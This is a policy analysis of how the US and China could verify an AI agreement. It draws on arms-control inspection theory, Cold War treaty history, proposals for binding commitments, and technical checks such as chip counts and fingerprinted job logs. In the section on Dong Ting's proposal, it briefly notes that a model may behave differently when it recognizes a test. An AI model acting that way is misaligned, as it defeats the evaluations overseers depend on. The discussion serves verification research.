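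An inspection regime must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but reveal so little else that the inspecting government would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or out-arm its rival. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating is still safe for the country being inspected.

The minimum inspection needed to deter cheating rises when a cheater could succeed quickly, when success would shift the balance of power sharply, and when the forbidden activity resembles ordinary civilian work. The maximum a state will accept falls when the inspected site holds other secrets or the state is generally closed. Coe and Vaynman found that detection never has to be certain, because both sides lose something if the agreement ends. They also found that if inspectors could learn nothing beyond the fact being checked, some level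 of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting cheating was.

The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that inspect each other. A deal is impossible if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either state, even if the other could open its sites at little risk. The two states may also open to different degrees, which matters when one of them asks for equal treatment.

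An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the United States and China agree on a ceiling for training runs. A government that secretly breaks it gains 30 points if it isn't caught and loses 70 if it is. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, *p*, reaches 30 percent, where 70*p* = 30(1 − *p*). Press reports, court records and satellites already provide some chance of detection, higher in the United States than in China, and each inspection visit adds five percentage points. The agreement is worth 12 points a year to each government, but the host loses some points with each visit because inspectors learn some of its secrets. China loses more per visit because inspectors may also see military or Party work at its sites.

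| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a cheat without visits | 20% | 5% |
| Visits a year needed to reach 30% | 2 | 5 |
| Loss from each visit | 2 points | 3 points |
| Most visits a year worth accepting | 6 | 4 |

China would have to accept five visits but can accept at most four, so there is no deal. A quota of five visits for each side would leave the United States two points better off and China three points worse off, even though the terms would be identical.

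Better procedures could change this. If they cut China's loss to two points a visit, China could accept up to six, and five visits on each side would work. But if American companies then found that visits revealed their training methods, and their loss rose to three points a visit, the United States could accept no more than four, while China would still need to accept at least five. Three visits in the United States and five in China would satisfy both governments, but no equal number would. A Chinese government that had publicly demanded reciprocity would find it hard to accept more visits than it made.

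The example simplifies the theory, which sets the upper limit at the point where the inspecting side would exploit what it had learned. The historical cases are closer to the theory. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for Iraq's banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid the weapons programs and guarded him. Washington was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA penetrated some of the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

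A right to inspect American bases would not have reduced the risk that inspections of Saddam's palaces posed to him. Beijing has a similar problem, since inspectors of Chinese AI might also see how the Party keeps power, although Iraq, unlike China, was a defeated country under sanctions.

Between the world wars, British naval leaders opposed inspection of arms stocks partly because it would show how small the stocks were and make France doubt British promises of protection. The Chinese government might likewise oppose declaring its advanced chips if it had fewer than its rivals assumed. The great powers were able to limit battleships in that period without inspections because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the shipyards.

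### Three inspections or seven

From 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Washington and Moscow spent years arguing over an equal quota of inspections.

In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy that he would accept two to four inspections, which he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary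 of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the American records, notes that Dean had held the conversations informally and without an interpreter.

In the nuclear test ban talks, the Americans had reduced their demand to seven on-site inspections a year by February 1963, while the Soviets still offered only two or three. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would allow no inspections at all, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty the two countries signed three weeks later banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests.

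In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) argues that the proposed quotas of three and seven visits were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should live with, and did not come from seismology. The two sides did not dispute that the quota would be equal. Khrushchev often said that more than three visits would amount to spying, and that the American controls would subject Soviet defense "to the will of a third party". Coe and Vaynman report that American analysts in 1963 thought the Soviets mainly feared that inspectors would collect targets for a nuclear strike. The Soviet Union was the more secretive country, so it had more to lose from the same number of visits.

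### Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on inspectors in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Satellites could count fixed silos, but these missiles were carried on launchers that could move at night.

In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials came to worry that Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods at American sites unrelated to the treaty. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into even a cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. Coe and Vaynman also found that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe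 for itself, expecting the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. Chinese officials would therefore have some reason to question whether an American offer of equal access was serious.

The Soviet position moved in the opposite direction after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would reveal how disorganized the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders outvoted him. Several had concluded that the armed forces were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were proposing that inspectors go inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted to keep them at the gates.

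The final INF Treaty let each country station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one plant in the other, for up to 13 years. American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah. They could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history of the inspections.

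Votkinsk was difficult because it still assembled a missile that the treaty allowed, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters, so American inspectors could use an imaging device to measure a missile inside its railcar without seeing its other details. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look inside. The Soviets still complained that the device recorded images a few centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

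Magna did not have this problem. It had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II, and the United States nominated it "for reasons of reciprocity". Soviet inspectors there could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles leaving the plant, but the treaty did not give them the imaging checks that Votkinsk required. The two governments had equal status and one permanent site each, but the inspection methods depended on what each factory made. If, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went a year without making missiles that looked like the banned ones, both countries would lose their right to monitor a plant.

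The results were also unequal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to a text on the American inspection agency in the Distant Reader collection. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the agency conducted 452 inspections, not counting its permanent presence at Votkinsk, and escorted 270 foreign teams at American sites. Both sides had to reach zero, so the one with more missiles destroyed more and received more visits.

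The 1991 START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, extended on-site inspection. Four former Soviet states gained the right to inspect American sites, though Russians made most of the visits, a State Department official told *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2012). The American mission at Votkinsk continued under START, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

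These cases support the theory but also expose a weakness in it. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials believed at the time, and Soviet beliefs changed faster than the secrets at stake. A new Soviet leadership reassessed the risk, and the Americans found a less revealing way to check. The theory could explain a similar change in Beijing afterwards but would do little to predict it. The Soviet Union was also roughly equal to the United States in nuclear weapons, whereas China would be opening its laboratories as the weaker AI power.

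### Inspectors throughout the laboratory

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes equal inspection of AI companies that would go much further than the gates, which it calls "whole-lab inspection". It argues that human inspectors could do the job now, in response to people who say that a slowdown must wait for technology that can check AI development without revealing secrets.

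The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access to laboratories and data centers, and read-only access to company messages, work logs, code repositories and records of computing use. According to the proposal, most of this would require little new equipment, because companies already record what their employees and machines do. The inspectors could also question staff and use AI agents to search the records for violations.

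With that access, inspectors could enforce rules too detailed to enforce by counting chips. They could check which jobs used the most computing power and whether AI systems were doing AI research without human direction. They could examine the data developers use in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns particular skills, and allow training on only some subjects. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised.

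In a separate step, inspectors would look for hidden projects by auditing chip manufacturers' production and sales, comparing the total with the computing power at declared sites, and checking satellite images and electricity use for undeclared sites. This step resembles the chip accounting that Scher and Thiergart proposed, and it conflicts less with Cai's limits than the rest of the plan does, although it would probably require Huawei to open its production records.

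The rest of the plan conflicts with Cai's objections. Code repositories and work logs contain the engineering parameters she wants to protect, and inspectors who decide which post-training data a company may use have to examine that data. Read-only access would keep inspectors from changing files but not from learning from them. Because Cai objects to exposing these materials at all, giving China the right to read equivalent files in San Francisco would not resolve her objection.

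The writers reply that companies' secrets already leak. Employees change jobs and publish research, foreign governments can bribe insiders, and hackers can break into networks or hide spyware in hardware. They therefore think mutual inspection would not change much. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, this would mean that the trade-off has almost disappeared and a deal should always be possible.

The claim is partly plausible. Chinese developers follow closely behind American ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI could not be certain of keeping out a determined state. But theft is slow, incomplete and risky, while an inspector with a company login could read everything at once. The examples offered for the claim also come mostly from American companies, so they are little evidence that Washington can see into Chinese laboratories. If it could see enough, it would not need inspectors there. A defender of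 the claim could reply that stolen secrets arrive too late to reveal a violation in progress. That is a good argument for inspection, but it implies that inspectors would learn things that spies do not.

The comparison with nuclear inspections is also weaker than the writers suggest. They argue that if Americans and Russians could count warheads on each other's bases, inspectors can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But counting a warhead does not reveal how to build one, while an AI company's logs would reveal its research as well as its compliance. At Votkinsk, the negotiators went to great trouble to keep inspectors from learning about a permitted missile.

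The plan's fallback would make matters worse in Beijing. If either country refused inspection, the other could slow its AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Since the United States already restricts China's access to chips, Chinese officials would probably read this as a threat. The writers expect the politics to change if AI becomes dangerous enough to frighten both governments, but that might not make either government less afraid of the other's inspectors.

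### When the same records reveal more to one side

Even identical access might give the two governments different amounts of information. Daley points out that the AI tools inspectors use to find a forbidden training run can also extract information from innocent data. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government could also store the data and analyze it later with better tools. If American tools remained stronger, Washington would learn more from Chinese records than Beijing would from American ones.

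Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears such analysis restricts the data it provides, the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the request deepens the fear. He therefore wants the parties to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country verify what inspectors collected and kept. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state. He also warns that a government expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to accept monitoring, so Washington could be the one to refuse.

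If one government stops cooperating, reciprocity lets the other close its own sites in return. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures a year after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The warhead counts that Americans had already collected lost value as Russian forces changed. But inspectors who had learned a training method could go on using it after the laboratory had shut them out.

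## Binding US commitments: whether Beijing would move only if Washington is bound too

Equal access would protect China only while the United States kept to the agreement, so before the first inspection Beijing would want to know what would stop Washington from collecting the information and then withdrawing. On this argument, China will refuse checks on its AI developers as long as the United States is free to abandon or ignore an agreement. Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly set this condition for AI, so the argument rests on how China has behaved in other areas and how well the United States has kept its promises to other countries.

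China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Barack Obama did not submit to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. In June 2025 American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that those inspectors had monitored, and the Chinese foreign ministry objected that the sites were under international safeguards. A Chinese general could easily cite this case against letting inspectors in, even though inspection did not cause the bombing, since the sites' locations were already well known.

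Beijing has sometimes accepted outside checks when Washington was not bound. China opened its auditors' files in 2022 without any American promise to stop threatening Chinese companies with delisting. It also stayed in the Paris climate agreement, which requires reports and expert reviews, after the United States left in 2020 and again in January 2026. But an American exit did not put China at a military disadvantage in those cases. Beijing would have much more to lose if it kept to a ceiling on AI training and the United States dropped it.

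### What binds American developers now

A Chinese negotiator would find very little American law to rely on. The only federal requirement that developers report large training runs came from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

| Instrument | Duties of developers | Legal force | Who can end it |
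|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests | Federal emergency production powers | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, board oversight | None | Any company that signed |
| California law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The state, or Congress by overriding it |
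| New York law, in force from January 2027 | Keep a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | The state, or Congress by overriding it |

Six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord covers controls, audits and board oversight, and that it is voluntary for now but leaves open turning its measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it does not name a government auditor or a common method of testing. Each company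 could choose its own auditor and tests, which would give Beijing little to check.

The state laws have penalties, but companies report to state offices, and a state cannot make a treaty with China. The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws in the courts. At the federal level, Lee and Hedlin found in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Washington could therefore struggle to supply even the information that the incident channel with Beijing needs.

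Trump made a binding US commitment look even less likely at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (his abbreviation for superintelligence) and would not allow it to happen. He added that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful managing, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

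Trump's phrase "anything to control" would cover a compute ceiling between two countries as easily as a United Nations rule. His statement can also be read more narrowly, since "globalist" usually refers to international bodies and his government had agreed to a dialogue with China only two months before. The Chinese account of his meeting with Xi on the day of the statement also records him calling for cooperation on superintelligence, though it describes no agreed safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted. Xi called for coordination on AI the same day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. While Trump's position stands, Xi can go on doing so without much risk that Washington will ask to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

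### What it would take to bind Washington

A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all 100 vote. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles. Neither route would normally be enough to let a Chinese inspector into OpenAI, because an agreement between governments does not by itself give anyone the right to enter a private company. Congress would also have to pass a law creating that right and setting penalties for refusing entry.

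*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, Congress passed the law to carry it out in October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants began in 2000. The law shows that Washington can open private sites to foreign inspectors. It also lets a company insist on a warrant and lets the president refuse any inspection he thinks may threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right of refusal. If Congress wrote an AI law the same way, an American president could block the inspections that mattered most to Beijing.

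A US president can leave a treaty more easily than join one. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. Jimmy Carter used the same power to Beijing's benefit when he recognized the People's Republic and ended the American defense treaty with Taiwan. In 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. A domestic law is harder to undo, since a president needs Congress to repeal it. He could stop enforcing it, but companies would still have to worry that his successor would enforce it. A law that required American developers to file reports and admit inspectors might therefore reassure Beijing more than the treaty it was meant to carry out.

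China would probably want a way out as well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found no conditions for ending the whole treaty in agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. Most instead have rules for a country that wants to leave. Finke argues that governments will insist on such rules for AI because their view of its risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a government without a legal exit is more likely to cheat. He recommends four months' notice, about the time the fastest frontier data center construction has taken so far, so that members have time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. If China trails the United States by about six months, four months is a short warning.

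Washington could build some commitments into its AI systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make credible promises about powerful AI, discusses writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that a model is trained to follow. But training does not always produce the intended behavior, and the paper acknowledges that countries cannot yet reliably prove to each other how their systems will behave. It also warns that better ways of making promises could help adversaries coerce Washington into making them.

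### The test ban China keeps but has not ratified

China's conduct on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best evidence that Beijing matches American commitments. Both governments signed the treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it cannot take effect until they and seven other countries do, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

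China has never fully explained in public why it has not ratified the treaty. People's Daily's *外交部：中国核力量是慑止核战争不可或缺的力量* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China had kept its moratorium on testing for 30 years, wanted the treaty to take effect soon and was preparing to carry it out at home. She did not explain the delay. In earlier years officials said the legislature was reviewing the treaty. Outside specialists usually suppose that Beijing is waiting for the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

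Washington has since moved further from ratifying the test ban treaty. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In October 2025 Trump ordered preparations for nuclear testing. The Russian foreign ministry called the order a direct threat to the moratorium, Interfax reported. Trump has also accused China and Russia of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny.

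China does take part in the treaty's monitoring. The network is to have 337 facilities that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles, and more than 90 percent are already in service. The treaty assigns twelve of them to China. The treaty's organization certified the first Chinese station only in December 2016, twenty years after China signed, and had certified five by early 2018. In 2020 the State Department complained that China had interrupted the data from its stations. The organization replied that transmissions had been normal since August 2019.

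The treaty also allows on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, but only once it is in force. China had argued for a high bar, and when it signed, it declared that it would oppose any use of espionage to abuse the right to verify. Beijing therefore benefits quite well from the treaty not being in force, because the remote sensors operate but on-site inspections cannot take place. Inspectors might otherwise have been able to test Trump's accusation against China.

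Britain and France ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1998 and Russia did so in 2000, all without waiting for Washington. China would have given up almost nothing by following them, because without US ratification the treaty would still not have been in force and inspectors could not have come. That China has not ratified suggests that Beijing dislikes being more tightly bound than Washington, even on paper, though it may also want to keep the option of testing. Russia openly objected to such unequal status in 2023, when it revoked its ratification to match the US position.

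China and the United States both deposited their ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. China's legislature had approved the convention the previous December, before the US Senate voted, so Beijing had prepared to accept inspectors without being sure that Washington would. An American commitment may have helped persuade Beijing, but it was not the only reason China joined.

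### Support for a protocol that Washington rejected

China's record on biological weapons is weaker evidence of willingness to accept verification. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk. China could object to AI inspections on the same grounds.

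Beijing has called for new talks ever since. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers jointly asked for a legally binding protocol with a verification mechanism, and blamed the United States for blocking one. But as long as Washington refuses, China can make this request without giving anything up. During negotiations on the draft, China was more cautious. It sought limits on visits to facilities and, with other developing countries, looser controls on technology exports. Nobody knows whether it would have signed the final text.

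A government's unilateral actions are a better guide. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention send each other a yearly report on their high-security laboratories and biodefense programs. The United States publishes its reports, while China shares its own only with other governments. China could publish them without American permission and without revealing anything that other members do not already have.

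Washington could test China's support for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. If American diplomats turned that into a draft agreement, Beijing would have to say which laboratories it would open. Xi's calls for a global framework on AI could be tested the same way. They may or may not reflect real interest in verification, and an American refusal to negotiate makes it impossible to tell.

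### A draft treaty that would bind both

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an example of a fully binding agreement. The institute, an American research group, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The draft would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly for decades.

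The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2023 American order and less than DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site and may examine all the training code and data. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared and monitored facility. Those 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Governments would have 120 days to compile a register of their clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update it every 90 days.

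The United States and China would form the first executive council, which would decide by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a joint technical body. The two governments would also run separate verification programs with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Neither government would therefore have to trust a neutral inspector. A country could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to give up or disable its chip clusters. Even then, other members could use force to stop it from building superintelligence.

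The draft's rules on suspicious sites have a weakness. Each country can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year and must open the site within 24 hours, but the council must first approve each inspection by consensus. While the council has only two members, Washington could block an inspection in Virginia and Beijing could block one in Guizhou. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Routine checks on declared sites would continue, but neither government could force the other to open a hidden one.

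The draft assumes that leaders in both capitals fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, and Trump's words in Shenzhen suggest that he still was not. The draft also asks Washington to regulate private companies and research far more tightly than any current law does. It asks Beijing to let American officials interview Chinese researchers and to accept that other countries would offer asylum to Chinese whistleblowers. The asylum clause alone might lead the Ministry of State Security to oppose the draft. And because companies could keep running the models they already have, the strongest American models would stay ahead, and Beijing has most reason to refuse a freeze that preserves an American lead.

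Scher and colleagues also describe earlier stages that require much less. In one, each country would confidentially disclose each year its most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of its data centers, but not model weights or algorithms. It would also give notice of large training runs.

In an earlier paper, Scher and Thiergart imagined Beijing as the side demanding inspection. In their scenario, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, China threatens war, and the two governments agree on checks that fall mostly on the United States because it has most of the chips. China might receive access to older American models or a share of the economic gains in return. This hypothetical scenario shows how much Beijing's terms for consenting could depend on what American developers do next.

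### China's secrets would remain

One objection is that American participation may be necessary but would not resolve China's own concerns about secrecy. Even if Congress bound every American developer, an inspector at a data center in Guizhou could still see who rented the chips.

The objection is largely right, but a binding American commitment could change what Beijing is willing to accept. In the invented example of equal inspections, China valued the agreement at only 12 points, while the five required visits meant a loss of 15, or 3 per visit. Suppose the value was low because Beijing expected the Americans to leave. If a durable American law raised it to 16, China could accept the five visits, even though the law would not protect any secrets. But no such increase would help if what inspectors might see threatened the Party's hold on power.

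Verification could be less risky for Beijing if Washington promised not to use declared chip data against Chinese companies. That promise would be easier to believe if Congress wrote it into law. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and the CIA's record with the inspections in Iraq gives Beijing reason to doubt that intelligence agencies would respect it.

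## A narrow technical scope: checking one claim without opening the laboratory

Some researchers want Washington and Beijing to check as little as possible, because a government cannot misuse information it never receives. Engineers would confirm a single fact, such as whether a group of chips only ran a finished model or also trained a new one, without learning anything about the model, its training data or its users. If this worked, it would address much of Beijing's worry about secrecy. But a government could confirm that one fact and still miss a violation elsewhere, and both governments would have to trust the tools.

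*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea directly to the two countries. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, and the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues on AI safety, published it on 24 November. It examines how to turn a general goal into a concrete claim that another government can check, and groups the ways of checking it into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and contact with officials and companies. The Chinese researchers' participation does not commit Beijing to anything, but it is a sign that scholars in China can discuss US-China verification in public.

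### Proof before trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has made one of the clearest Chinese arguments for this route. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that governments are wrong to try to rebuild trust before cooperating. She argues that Cold War arms control went ahead without trust because seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections meant that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

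According to Dong, Beijing and Washington each doubt the other's way of showing that AI is safe. Beijing sees tests built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in an open pledge of safety that no outsider can verify. Dong would replace both with evidence that third parties can test. Before release, evaluators would examine whether models can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. After release, systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let an outsider confirm that an event had happened without learning the model's weights or data.

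Dong acknowledges that governments would still argue over where to put the red lines and where the test data came from, and that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. She therefore wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". She does not say whether foreign evaluators would work inside China. Her condition that checks expose neither weights nor trade secrets is close to the limit Cai Cuihong set in May when refusing audits, so a method that met Dong's condition might be acceptable to both.

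Xiao Qian, of the same Tsinghua center, supports a narrow scope in a looser sense. In May she called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and urged the two countries to concentrate on "narrow, issue-specific areas", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao (2026) was more specific in September, proposing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare experience as models change, on subjects such as evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. One of her aims was "building technical confidence".

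Xiao wrote about exchanges and did not propose that either country check the other, but her working group could become the place where engineers from both countries try out verification tools. She thinks the main obstacles are political, and she asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington's November chip rule went against that advice.

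The word "verifiable" in Chinese sources also needs careful interpretation. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) reported that the computer scientist He Jifeng called in November for AI that is explainable, verifiable and traceable. He was talking about building reliable systems, so his remarks are not evidence about inspection between states.

### From a goal to a claim

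If the two governments want to prevent anyone from secretly building a far more capable model, negotiators must first turn that goal into a rule, because nobody can check "far more capable" directly. The rule might be that no developer may start a training run above 10^26 operations without giving notice. Negotiators then turn the rule into a claim about particular machines, each part of which engineers can test, such as "Between 1 March and 8 June, the 20,000 chips in hall B ran only the model registered in February and did not change its weights."

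Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, carried out this kind of translation for a range of possible rules. An order to stop developing a dangerous model, for instance, becomes a search for a new model with higher performance and a suspicious training history. They found that most rules pose much the same problem, because inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer used before they can test them. They divide the work into four tasks, applied here to hall B:

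1. Confirm that the declared work happened as described. The outputs recorded for hall B really came from the registered model.
2. Confirm that the declared model, data and code have the required properties. The registered model passed the agreed safety tests.
3. Account for all the computing in known data centers. Hall B did nothing else in its spare hours.
4. Confirm that nobody has a hidden data center, or enough scattered chips to do the same job.

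The claim about hall B covers the first and third tasks for one building. It does not establish that the model is safe or that the owner has no other chips. Baker and colleagues also warn that a government could verify a technical limit perfectly and still need to analyze separately whether the limit deals with the danger.

### What a chip count can show

The simplest evidence for checking a ceiling on compute is the number of chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but in a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips. If it achieves 35 percent of its peak, slightly less than in the earlier data center example, one chip completes 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

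A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3 × 10^21 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations therefore takes about 33,000 chips. That number depends on the length of the run and how efficiently the developer uses the chips.

| Length of run | Chips needed at 35% of peak | Chips needed at 60% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 33,000 | 19,000 |
| 200 days | 17,000 | 9,600 |
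| 365 days | 9,100 | 5,300 |

Inspectors can use the count to rule out violations by companies with too few chips. A company with 20,000 chips running at 35 percent of peak speed could complete at most about 6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, so it could not have broken the ceiling in that time. Inspectors could establish this without seeing its code, customers or models. For companies of this size, an accurate count every three months would be one of the useful checks that reveal the least.

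A chip count proves much less about the largest companies, which are also the ones the two governments would be most concerned about. An owner of 200,000 chips could carry out six such runs at once, or none, and the count would be the same.

Hidden sites also limit verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 H100s, and it cautions that nobody has established how small a site must be to escape notice. 10,000 H100s running at 35 percent of peak would reach 10^26 operations in about 11 months, so a builder who stayed just below that size could break the ceiling in about a year.

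### Oversight-based checks

The tools Baker and colleagues describe fit fairly easily into Shih and colleagues' three groups. The oldest tools depend on people: inspectors and auditors who examine records, employees who report violations, and officials who interview staff. A government could set up most of these without new technology. Their reliability is hard to judge, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

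To check hall B in this way, an official would read the job records, ask the operators what they had run and look for inconsistencies. The official would learn who worked there and when, and perhaps who the customers were. A visit without special tools would add little. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing.

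Whistleblowing would be particularly difficult in China. An engineer who told a foreign agency about a secret training run could face years in prison under state secrets laws, and Beijing is unlikely to exempt such disclosures. A weaker alternative would have Chinese regulators question Chinese companies and send the results to Washington. But *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, concludes that developers' self-reports do not replace outside verification. Washington would probably view a report from Beijing the same way.

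### Proof-based checks

A second approach lets outsiders test records without reading them. The operator of hall B would log each job, including the model, the input and the output, and compute a fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. The operator would hand over the fingerprints every day, which would reveal nothing about the contents. Later the inspecting government would pick some jobs at random. A machine that both sides trusted would run those jobs again, compare the results with the log and report only whether they matched.

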